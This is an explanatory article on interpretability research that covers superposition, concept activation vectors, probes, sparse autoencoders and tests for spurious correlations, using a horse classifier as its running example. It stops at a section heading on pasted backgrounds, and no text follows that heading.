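# Aligning neural network representations with human concepts: training for it and measuring it afterwards

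## What does it mean for a network to represent a human concept?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "horse", through many simple arithmetic steps. Researchers often want to know whether the numbers computed along the way correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as stripes, sarcasm or a wheel. Some search a trained network for human concepts, while others train the network so that chosen concepts end up in chosen parts of it. Both groups make claims like "this network represents the concept *horse*", which can mean several different things.

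### Layers, activations and directions

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The list that a layer computes for an input is its activation, or representation, of that input, and each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so each input, such as a photograph, has a position in each layer's activation space.

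A direction in that space is a fixed way of weighting the entries. For an activation *h* and a direction *v*, the sum *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*<sub>d</sub>*h*<sub>d</sub> is a score that measures how far the photograph lies along the direction. A single neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. If photographs of horses mostly score high along *v* and other photographs mostly score low, *v* is a candidate for the network's horse direction.

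Finding such a direction requires a concept dataset, a set of inputs labelled by whether a named concept is present. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) studies ResNet50, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its labelled images come from Broden, a collection whose masks mark the part of each image that an object occupies. For each of 148 object concepts, the study used 50 images with the object and 50 without it to find a direction, and 100 of each to test it. One of the concepts was "horse", and horses tend to stand on grass. If the horse photographs mostly show pasture, a direction that separates them from other photographs may follow the animal, the grass, or some mixture.

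### Why a concept need not have its own neuron

A feature is any property of the input that a layer stores, whether or not people have a word for it. Networks can spread a feature over many neurons, and one neuron can help store many features. This is called distributed coding, and it means a network can represent horses without having a neuron that responds only to horses. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic.

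*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In a layer with two neurons and two features, say "horse" and "pasture", the simplest arrangement assigns one neuron to each feature. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to horses and to pasture. The layer loses no information, because the directions are still at right angles and projecting the activations onto each one recovers its feature exactly.

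In superposition, the layer holds more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, so some of the directions must overlap, and a score along one picks up part of another. For example, the two-neuron layer can hold a third feature, "fence", if the three directions are 120 degrees apart. A photograph that contains only a horse, with strength *t*, then scores *t* along the horse direction and −*t*/2 along the other two. A ReLU removes the negative scores, which makes the readout perfect. But if horse and pasture occur together at equal strength, each scores only *t*/2. Photographs of a horse behind a fence in a pasture are common, and if all three features occur at equal strength, the activations cancel to zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can then distinguish the input from one with none of the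 features.

Superposition is therefore useful when few features are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features. Large layers also have room for more features than the two-neuron case suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

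Researchers dispute how much of this happens in large trained networks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in an essay that the field had misread its standard examples of polysemantic neurons. One of them fires for the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, and he reinterprets it as a detector of pointed objects. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects in the same article that making sense of some of what a neuron does is far from a guaranteed complete picture. Older experiments by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, also give reason for caution, because the inputs that most strongly activated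 a *random* direction showed a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. On the other side, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in one standard component of language models form as sparse a set of features as the directions that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks built for that purpose.

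This dispute matters less for human concepts than one might expect. Each neuron is itself a direction, so a search over directions includes the neurons. Even a neuron with a single main meaning may not match a human category. For example, "pointed object" is neither "fox" nor "car".

### Two approaches

Post-hoc measurement studies a trained network without changing its weights. The researcher feeds it a concept dataset, records the activations, and looks for a direction or some other pattern that separates photographs with horses from the rest, usually by fitting a small classifier called a probe. The researcher can also alter the activations, which is called an intervention, and record how the output changes. These methods work on any network whose activations are accessible, including one that somebody else trained for another purpose. But nothing in such a network's training required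 it to represent "horse" in one place, or at all.

In training-time alignment, the developer decides in advance which part of the activation should represent a concept, then adds a loss (a penalty that training tries to reduce), a layer or a constraint so that this part follows the concept labels. For instance, a concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled concepts and then computes its output from those predictions, so the developer knows where "horse" should be. However, the training itself requires concept labels, and a loss that rewards agreement with them does not by itself keep other information out of the "horse" variable or keep information about horses out of the rest of the network.

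### Six claims that need separate evidence

The word "representation" can refer to several different properties. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties of an internal state: it may carry information, the information may be useful for a goal, its format may be usable, and the system may actually use it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) requires that a unit be active when the concept is present and that it play the concept's functional role. Claims about a *named human* concept raise further questions, such as what else the variable identified with the concept contains and where else the concept occurs. The table sets out six claims.

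| Claim | What it asserts | In the horse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A classifier can predict the concept from the activations. | Given only the layer's numbers, a probe tells horse photographs from others better than chance. |
| Correctness | The variable follows the named concept, not something that merely goes with it. | The score is high for a horse in a stable and low for an empty pasture. |
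| Use | Changing the variable changes the output as the concept's meaning implies. | Lowering the horse score lowers the probability of the class "horse" and leaves "teapot" alone. |
| Purity | The variable carries no information beyond the concept. | Among photographs of horses, the score gives no hint whether the ground is grass or sand. |
| Confinement | The concept occupies its assigned place and no other. | With the horse variable removed, nothing else in the network reveals whether there is a horse. |
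| Coverage | The named concepts account for a stated share of the output. | The values of "horse", "saddle" and "fence" suffice to reproduce, say, 80% of the classifier's decisions. |

None of these claims implies the next. Suppose that 90 of 100 horse photographs show pasture, but only 10 of 100 other photographs do. A direction that tracks only pasture then sorts 180 of the 200 photographs correctly, so "horse" is decodable with 90% accuracy even though the direction contains no information about the animal beyond its correlation with pasture.

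A failed decoding test is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the type of decoder. Shi and colleagues analyze a layer with a single dimension that stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. When both features are rare, a decoder with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explains exactly half of the variance of each, however rare they are. A linear probe can therefore score low on a feature that a later, nonlinear layer could easily read.

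Even when a network represents a concept correctly, it may not use it. Baker and colleagues mention an image network trained only to sort objects into categories, a task that does not require knowing an object's pose. A linear decoder can still read pose from the network's middle layers, though not from its output layer. Shi and colleagues summarise a mathematical result by Hänni and colleagues showing that suitable one-layer networks with *random* weights make every combination of the form "A and B" approximately readable, so a probe for "horse and fence" could succeed even before the network is trained. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested trained networks and found that their learned representations met several criteria for concepts but failed those concerning causality.

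An intervention on a variable can have the expected effect even when the variable represents the wrong concept. In the horse classifier, raising a variable that tracks pasture may well raise the probability of "horse", just as raising a variable that tracks horses should.

A variable that tracks horses and affects the output correctly can still carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage. If the variable is 0.9 for horses on grass and 0.8 for horses on sand, later layers can recover the type of ground from the difference.

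Purity is a property of one variable, so the rest of the network may still hold a second copy of "horse". Baker and colleagues similarly warn against pushing modular explanations too far, because many groups of neurons may take part in a single function. Confinement also depends on the format of the information, because the layers *before* the horse variable must contain the information from which the network computes it, much as signals from the retina contain an object's identity in a form that a simple decoder cannot extract. A claim of confinement therefore has to specify which places count and which decoders have failed there.

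Finally, even a perfectly confined horse concept may explain little of what the classifier does, if most decisions depend on wheels, textures and properties nobody has named. Establishing some of the six claims does not establish the rest. For example, a variable can be pure and confined while later layers ignore it. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that their own six levels of evidence about features do not form a universal chain of implications.

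### Labels and concepts

All six claims refer to a concept, but experimenters have only labels to work with. Labels are human conventions, since somebody decided which photographs count as "horse". The concept is what people use to classify photographs that nobody has labelled.

The labels may come from annotators recruited for a dataset, from the researchers themselves, or from another model. Researchers also add their own rules. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, left out any object with fewer than 150 pictures in the collection, and any that filled less than 1% of the picture. The size threshold is sensible for an experiment, but it isn't part of what "horse" means, since a horse too far away to meet it is still a horse.

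Annotators can disagree because one of them overlooked an animal in the background, because the photograph is unclear, or because they draw the boundary of a concept differently. They have to decide, for example, whether to label a rocking horse, a mule, or a police horse with only its ears visible as a horse. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, observe that two people may connect even "apple" with different sensory information, one thinking of a sweet red fruit and the other of a tart green one, and still understand each other well enough. People have less shared understanding of "love" or "democracy". A dataset that records only the majority's answer does not distinguish a three-to-two split from a unanimous vote.

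With 100 positive and 100 negative test photographs, each wrong label can shift the measured accuracy by half a percentage point. Scattered errors mainly add noise, but systematic errors are worse. If annotators search carefully for horses in pictures of fields and miss them in pictures of towns, the labels associate "horse" with fields, and a probe that reproduced this mistake would score higher than one that correctly detected horses in both settings.

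Even flawless labels fit more than one concept. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. A network trained on a finite set of labelled photographs is in a comparable position. "Horse", "large animal with a mane" and "hoofed animal on grass" may pick out the same photographs in the dataset but differ on a lion, a cow or a horse on a beach. Rane and colleagues list several such failures, including a classifier that associated the label "wolf" with the snow behind the wolves.

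A network may even arrange its activations as people would arrange the corresponding ideas, with "man" related to "king" as "woman" is to "queen". In a position paper without new experiments, Rane and colleagues argue that such similarities are clues to human-like use of the concepts but do not guarantee it. The horse classifier's activations, for example, could place horses close to donkeys and far from cars, as a person would, while its output still depended on the grass.

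## How is a concept found in a network that is already trained?

Most searches for a concept such as "horse" use a procedure that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It produces a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that represents the concept in one layer of the network.

### From labelled photographs to a direction

The researcher

1. freezes the network's weights;
2. chooses a layer;
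3. runs positive photographs (with a horse) and negative ones (without) through the network and stores the layer's activation for each;
4. fits a direction *v* and a threshold that separate the positive activations from the negative ones;
5. tests the direction and the threshold on photographs that played no part in the fitting.

Testing a probe on new photographs is essential, because it can almost always fit the photographs it was trained on. A layer of an image classifier can compute tens of thousands of numbers per photograph, and in a space with that many dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate a hundred points, even with random labels. In ResNet50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could perfectly separate the training photographs for all 148 of their concepts. On new photographs, the same kind of probe was right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

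### Logistic regression and the difference of means

The common way to fit the direction is logistic regression. For an activation *h*, the probe computes the score *v*·*h* + *b* and turns it into a probability with the function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). Fitting means choosing *v* and *b* to minimise the loss

L(*v*, *b*) = −mean<sub>positives</sub> log σ(*v*·*h* + *b*) − mean<sub>negatives</sub> log(1 − σ(*v*·*h* + *b*)).

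A horse photograph with a score of 3 receives a probability of 0.95 and contributes 0.05 to its average. One with a score of −3 contributes 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the loss.

A simpler alternative is to subtract the mean activation of the negatives from that of the positives: *v* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this direction a Pattern-CAV. They derive it by predicting each neuron's activation from the label, the reverse of logistic regression, which predicts the label from the activations. The least-squares slope for a neuron is the covariance of its activation with the label, divided by the label's variance. For a yes-or-no label, that slope equals the difference between the neuron's two mean activations. To classify with this direction, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues place the threshold halfway between the scores of the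 two means, at ½(*μ*⁺·*v* + *μ*⁻·*v*).

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for "horse" and one for "pasture", and the researcher has ten photographs with a horse (the positives) and ten without (the negatives). Nine of the ten horses stand on pasture. One of the negatives shows an empty pasture, and the other nine show neither. The mean of the positives is (1, 0.9) and that of the negatives is (0, 0.1), so the direction is (1, 0.8). The means score 1.72 and 0.08 along this direction, and the threshold is halfway between them, at 0.9.

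| Photographs | Number | Activation (horse, pasture) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on pasture | 9 | (1, 1) | 1.8 | horse |
| Horse elsewhere | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | horse |
| Neither | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 | no horse |
| Empty pasture | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | no horse |

All 20 decisions are correct, but the cosine between the direction and the pure horse axis (1, 0) is only 1/√1.64 ≈ 0.78, where 1 would mean they coincide. Moving an activation along this direction to add "horse" also adds 0.8 units of pasture for each unit of horse. An unusually lush meadow with the activation (0, 1.2) scores 0.96 and is classified as a horse.

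A stronger correlation between horses and pasture makes the direction worse but does not lower the accuracy. If 99 of 100 horses stand on pasture and only 1 of 100 other photographs shows pasture, the direction becomes (1, 0.98), and its cosine with the pure horse direction (1, 0) is 0.71. The threshold moves to 0.99, and all 200 decisions are still correct.

Logistic regression does better than the difference of means on these 20 photographs. If it starts from zero weights, it gives every photograph a probability of 0.5, and the first step of gradient descent points exactly along the difference of means. After that, the two exceptions, the horse without pasture and the pasture without a horse, contribute most to the loss and turn the direction towards the horse axis. The pure horse axis also leaves the widest gap between the closest positive and the closest negative, 1 unit compared with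 0.16 for the difference of means.

But the advantage can reverse. Suppose instead that the first neuron computes horse plus brightness and the second computes only brightness, which varies a lot but is unrelated to horses. On average a horse adds (1, 0) to the activation, and the difference of means recovers exactly that. Logistic regression settles near (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the brightness. This direction detects horses very well, but its cosine with what a horse adds is only about 0.71. Pahde and colleagues, who take the idea from brain-imaging research, call such unrelated signals distractors.

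They also show that the scale of a neuron's activations matters. If one neuron's values become 1,000 times larger, its entry in the difference of means correctly grows by the same factor, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by that factor. Rescaling the activations first reduces the problem, but according to Pahde and colleagues, people often skip this step.

To measure the error in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose true direction they knew. They put timestamps on skin-lesion photographs, brightened X-rays of hands and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts. Each picture had a twin without the concept, and the difference between the twins' activations served as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, another image classifier, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the weights of a linear classifier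 were, although the linear classifier was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The result is convincing for marks that an experimenter can add and remove. Correlated concepts, such as horses and pasture, are harder, and the researchers leave separating them to future work.

Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present. The difference of means is the better starting point for finding out how the activation changes when the concept appears, for instance to test or edit the network, provided that nothing else regularly appears with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend the difference of means when labelled examples are few and a classifier when they are plentiful. In their experiments with everyday objects, though, the two directions were surprisingly similar, and pictures generated to match them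 were mostly indistinguishable.

### How layer, sample size and optimiser change the direction

A CAV belongs to one layer, and the same photographs give a different direction in another. Colours and edges are usually easiest to find in early layers, and more abstract concepts, such as a band-aid on a patient's skin, in layers closer to the output. Many researchers choose the layer where the probe is most accurate, which tends to be a late one. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that in several late layers, moving the activation along the "dog" direction did not favour the network's dog classes over others. They attribute this to a poorly aligned direction rather than to poor separability, since linear separability tends to improve with depth.

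As the number of examples per group rose from 10 to 250, classifiers kept improving, but the difference of means performed about the same. If 99 of 100 horses stand on pasture, averaging lets the one exception move the mean by only 1%, whereas a classifier can shift its whole boundary to fit it. In the 20-photograph example, adding a thousand photographs in the same proportions would leave the difference of means at (1, 0.8).

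With 50 examples per group, the directions for different objects also had an average cosine of 0.21 when computed by difference of means and 0.09 when computed by logistic regression. Most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the 0.21 suggests that the difference-of-means directions share something besides the objects.

The optimiser matters because the training photographs are perfectly separable. Once *v* separates them, doubling *v* and *b* lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimise it. Researchers keep only the direction, *v* divided by its length, but many directions separate the photographs equally well. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps down the slope of the loss, moves towards the direction with the widest gap, much like a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier built to maximise that gap. Adam, an optimiser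 that adapts the step size for each weight, arrives at significantly different weights.

Penalising large weights makes the solution finite but requires choosing the strength of the penalty. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier directions depend on this strength and, when data are scarce, even on the random seed, whereas the difference of means has no such settings. Two teams that both report "the horse direction in ResNet50" may therefore have different vectors, even if they used the same photographs.

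### Using the position of the concept in the picture

A convolutional network such as ResNet50 preserves the layout of the picture. Each layer consists of channels, which are small maps showing where some pattern occurs. If a layer has 2,000 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, an ordinary probe has 98,000 weights and can give the same pattern a different weight at each grid position. A spatially pooled probe first sums each channel over the grid and then fits 2,000 weights, so a pattern gets the same weight wherever it occurs.

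The pooled probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had far fewer weights than the unpooled ones but were slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.8% for logistic regression and from 80.4% to 82.3% for the difference of means. Pooling also made the "building" probes rely less on the upper corners of the photographs, which they had possibly used because sky often appears there.

Object masks like those in Broden allow a stricter fit. At each position of the grid, the probe computes a local score as a weighted sum of the channels. Training compares each score with the mask at that position, using the same kind of loss as before. This penalizes the probe for responding to the grass beside the horse, even when the photograph as a whole is a positive example.

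For "car", ordinary probes responded to wheels, roads and buildings, while segmentation probes responded most to shiny metal. The segmentation probes were less accurate on whole photographs, at 63.3% without pooling and 72.8% with it. But they were the most robust when the experimenters replaced the backgrounds, which helps test whether a probe has found the right concept. Averaging a pooled segmentation direction with a pooled logistic one brought accuracy back up to 84.8%.

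Masks are a lot of work to draw, and some concepts, such as "taken at night", have no specific location in a photograph to outline. Segmentation probes also tend to favour textures over the features that best distinguish an object, so they suit concepts like cars and horses better than most others.

### Concepts that no single direction separates

All these probes assume that a flat boundary can separate the positives from the negatives. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example of how this can fail. A classifier sorts animals into tigers, zebras, lions and cows, and a researcher looks for the concept "stripes" in it. The network was trained to keep the four species apart, which doesn't require a flat boundary with tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other.

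For instance, the activations might cluster at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, so the classifier works perfectly. But no line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The difference of means gives no direction at all, because both groups have a mean of (0, 0).

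Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They define the concept density at a point *h* as the average closeness of *h* to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones, where closeness decreases with distance. The density is positive near both the tigers and the zebras, so both clusters belong to the region for "stripes". Computing the density requires comparing *h* with every example, so in practice they fit a support vector classifier with a curved boundary, which needs only some of the examples.

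Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with linear probes on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in the last layers. Their explanation is that early layers have enough dimensions to make linear separation easy, while the last layers have few dimensions compared with the number of examples.

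This flexibility has drawbacks. A region has no single direction along which to push an activation, so tests that rely on one need a substitute. A curved boundary can also combine pieces of information that the network never combines. Even a linear probe raises this worry. In another of their experiments, they trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and then used a linear probe to recover the tumour's grade from the last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the network had discovered the grading system. However, doctors compute the grade from two Gleason scores, and the network received both as inputs, so the probe might have reconstructed the grade well even if the layer merely passed those scores on.

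### Matching single neurons to labels

An older approach requires no fitting. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled the Broden collection of annotated pictures and used it to check each unit of a network (one channel of a convolutional layer) against 1,197 visual concepts. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all pictures. They then compared the areas above this level with the annotators' masks for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, exceeded 4%.

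That threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the horse covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8/192 is about 4.2%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticises the method for this. Even the best examples shown reach at most 30%, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. A match also doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. Human raters, however, accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written for the same units.

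Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are more meaningful than random directions by randomly rotating the activation space of that same layer's 256 units. A rotation loses no information, and the network gives exactly the same outputs if the next step reverses it. But after the rotation, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so individual units in this network lined up with human concepts far more often than random directions did.

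Such a rotation affects a linear probe less, because the probe's direction can rotate with the space. A probe can also find a concept spread over many neurons. Both kinds of search can find only concepts that somebody has labelled, a limit that Bau and colleagues acknowledge for their method.

### Directions found without labels

With sparse autoencoders, researchers find directions first and name them afterwards. They train the autoencoder on many stored activations from a layer. For each activation *h*, the encoder computes a list of feature strengths *a*<sub>j</sub> = ReLU(*w*<sub>j</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>j</sub>), usually many more than the layer has neurons. The decoder then approximates *h* as a weighted sum of directions, *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, plus a constant. The training loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the feature strengths, added so that only a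 few features are active for any one input.

Researchers hope that each direction *d*<sub>j</sub> then stands for one concept. To find out which, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and proposes a name. The researcher can then test that name on labelled examples.

The autoencoder's loss does not refer to human categories, and a penalty on activity can favour different ones. In the example of the 20 photographs, suppose that all decoder directions have length 1. With one feature for "horse" and one for "pasture", the feature strengths add up to 20, because each horse on pasture activates both features. A third feature along (1, 1) can represent a horse on pasture by itself, with strength √2. Reconstruction remains perfect and the total falls to about 14.7. The autoencoder then has one feature for horses on pasture and another for horses elsewhere, but none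 for horses in general.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept Component Analysis* that the field has no principled criterion for deciding when such a feature captures a concept. Pahde and colleagues also found that directions obtained without labels matched the known direction of their artificial concepts less precisely than the difference of means did. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that working without labels has a psychological advantage. Researchers have to scrutinise an unnamed direction before they can say anything about it, but they rarely question a direction fitted to horse photographs in the same way, because it is already named "horse".

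### Why a linear readout can work

Linear probes often succeed, although nobody designed the networks for them. Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for language models. They assume that some set of discrete concepts, such as topic, tense or sentiment, lies behind every text and determines both the context *x* and the next word. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which may be parts of words.) Their theorem states that a model trained to predict the next word ends up with a representation

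*f*(*x*) ≈ *A*·[log *p*(*z*₁ | *x*), …, log *p*(*z*<sub>ℓ</sub> | *x*)] + *b*,

where *p*(*z*<sub>i</sub> | *x*) lists the probabilities of the possible values of concept *i* given the context, and *A* is a fixed matrix. In words, the activation is approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of the concept probabilities.

The way a language model computes its output partly explains this. The model multiplies *f*(*x*) by a stored vector for each word, and the difference between the results for two words equals the logarithm of the ratio of the words' probabilities. Enough of these differences determine *f*(*x*). Since the concepts govern which words are likely, *f*(*x*) must reflect the probabilities of the concepts.

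The result fits logistic regression well because, for a yes-or-no concept, the probe's score *v*·*h* + *b* is meant to equal log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no), which is a linear combination of the quantities in the mixture.

The theorem needs three conditions, besides a model that has learned the word probabilities optimally:

- The word vectors must be diverse enough to span the whole representation space. Liu and colleagues argue that random initialisation and training make this almost certain.
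- The context must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. This is plausible for a long article about horse racing and much less so for a text that begins "The bank was".
- Any two words must imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, and the permitted difference shrinks as the context becomes more certain.

Liu and colleagues call the conditions mild and defend the last one by noting that most words relate to only a few concepts. But "neighed" and "barked" suggest very different animals, so the last condition may not be mild.

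Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only a mixture of concepts, so a probe for "horse" has to undo the mixing for that concept. If the concepts have more possible values than the representation has dimensions, no linear method can recover all of them exactly, and Liu and colleagues rely on sparsity to narrow down the solutions. The theorem applies to the final representation, from which a language model computes its next word. It doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers often place their probes, or image classifiers such as ResNet50.

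Liu and colleagues used the theorem to redesign the sparse autoencoder. They removed the ReLU from the encoder and applied the sparsity penalty to approximate probabilities instead of their logarithms, because a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present. To evaluate the features, they trained linear classifiers on 27 pairs of texts that differ in one concept and used them to estimate the concepts' log-probabilities. Across models from three families, the features of their best version correlated with these estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for standard sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new features often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. The same theorem justifies the linear classifiers, so the higher correlations show only that two linear methods agree, and both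 could have missed the concept in the same way.

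## Why can an accurate probe have learned the wrong thing?

A probe can match the labels on new photographs by detecting pasture instead of horses, as the direction in the 20-photograph example partly did. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but isn't causally necessary for it. They investigated how much ordinary probes in ResNet50 depend on such features.

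### A horse probe trained without horses

Their main experiment trains a second probe that never sees the concept. For "horse", the researcher

1. trains an ordinary logistic-regression probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without;
2. runs this probe on further photographs without horses and collects 50 false positives, which are photographs that the probe wrongly classifies as "horse";
3. trains a second probe to separate the false positives from the original 50 negatives, as if the false positives showed horses;
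4. tests both probes on the same 200 new photographs, half of which show a horse.

The direction of the second probe is a false-positive CAV. Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the second probes, though trained without the object, achieved 24 of the 31 percentage points that the ordinary probes gained over guessing. The two directions for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

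The false positives also give hints about what the first probe responds to. For "car" they suggest roads and buildings, and for "building" they suggest sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then removed the shared part from the ordinary direction. With both directions scaled to length 1, they computed

*v*<sub>cured</sub> = *v*<sub>ordinary</sub> − (*v*<sub>fp</sub>·*v*<sub>ordinary</sub>) *v*<sub>fp</sub>,

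which is perpendicular to the false-positive direction *v*<sub>fp</sub>. Pictures generated to match the original "car" direction contained vegetation and pieces of road, and these were much less prominent after the subtraction.

The researchers conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. They don't claim that the directions miss the concept altogether. In the layer they mainly studied, moving activations along their "dog" direction did favour the network's dog classes.

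### How much of the overlap is built in?

The 74% is hard to dismiss because the test photographs were new and their labels were real. The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence, for reasons that follow from the procedure and that the experiment does not rule out.

The first probe, which was trained on photographs of horses, selected the false positives. If a researcher picks any direction, even a random one, collects photographs that score high along it, and trains a new probe to recognise them, the new probe's direction will partly overlap with the original one. Some overlap would therefore appear even if the first probe had learned nothing about horses or pastures.

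Both probes also use the same 50 negatives. If three groups of 50 photographs were drawn at random, subtracting the mean of the third group from the means of the first and second would give two directions that share the third group's noise. With noise spread over many dimensions, their cosine would be about 0.5, even though the labels mean nothing. The experiment used logistic regression instead of means, and real objects add a signal to the noise, so one can't just subtract 0.5 from 0.62. But zero is the wrong baseline, and "sink" and "toilet" are a fair comparison only if their probes shared negatives too.

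Some of what the two directions share may also belong to the concept itself. The false positives for "dog" suggest that the first probe responds to features of living animals. Cats share fur, eyes and legs with dogs, and these are real features of a dog, unlike a road, which is a spurious cue for a car. A probe trained on cats and sheep can therefore find many dogs because it has learned part of the concept. Subtracting its direction would remove that part along with the background.

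Missed labels probably matter less. Suppose annotators overlooked a horse in 1% of the negatives, and the first probe accepts 80% of those photographs and 20% of the other negatives. Then about 4% of the false positives, or two in 50, would contain a horse.

Three changes to the experiment would settle most of this:

- Shuffle the labels before training the first probe and repeat the other steps. The resulting cosine is the overlap that the procedure creates on its own.
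- Give the second probe its own 50 negatives.
- Choose the horse-free positives without using a probe, for example by taking photographs that annotators labelled "grass" or "fence" but not "horse".

If a probe trained on grass and fences still recognised horse photographs 74% of the time, the cues would clearly come from the surroundings.

### Three tests besides accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three further tests, all of which use the object masks in the Broden collection or changes to the test photographs.

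The first, which they call hard accuracy, is the probe's accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds. They keep the object and replace everything around it with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept. A probe that relies on pasture should fail this test.

The second test, the segmentation score, measures where in the picture the probe's evidence comes from. A linear probe's score is the sum of the contributions from each position in the layer's grid, with the constant *b* divided evenly among the positions. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's mask. If positions on the horse contribute +6 in total and positions on the grass +4, the segmentation score is 0.6.

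The third test, augmentation robustness, compares a photograph *x* with an altered version *T*(*x*) that should leave the concept unchanged. The alterations are a horizontal flip, conversion to grey, added noise and a new background. If Δ is the difference between the two activations and *v* has length 1, then

robustness = 1 − mean of |*v*·Δ| / ‖Δ‖.

The value is 1 if the alteration changes the activation only at right angles to the concept direction, leaving the probe's score unchanged, and 0 if the whole change lies along that direction.

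| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy, replaced background | Positive evidence inside mask | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Pooled logistic regression | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pooled difference of means | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
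| Pooled segmentation | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 83% to 55%, five points above guessing. The pooled segmentation probe's accuracy falls less, from 73% to 61%.

If a probe's positive evidence were spread evenly over the photograph, its segmentation score would equal the share of the photograph that the object fills, so 0.161 could be good for small objects and poor for large ones. Evidence outside the object's mask may also come from the object, because each position in a late layer collects information from a large part of the photograph. The score is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same photographs than as an absolute measure.

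Robustness can be even more misleading on its own. In a layer with 98,000 numbers, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given change, so its expected robustness is about 0.997. This is higher than the ordinary classifier's robustness to any of the four alterations, but a random direction is useless for detecting whether a picture contains a horse. High robustness is informative only for a probe that also detects the concept.

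### Problems with pasted backgrounds

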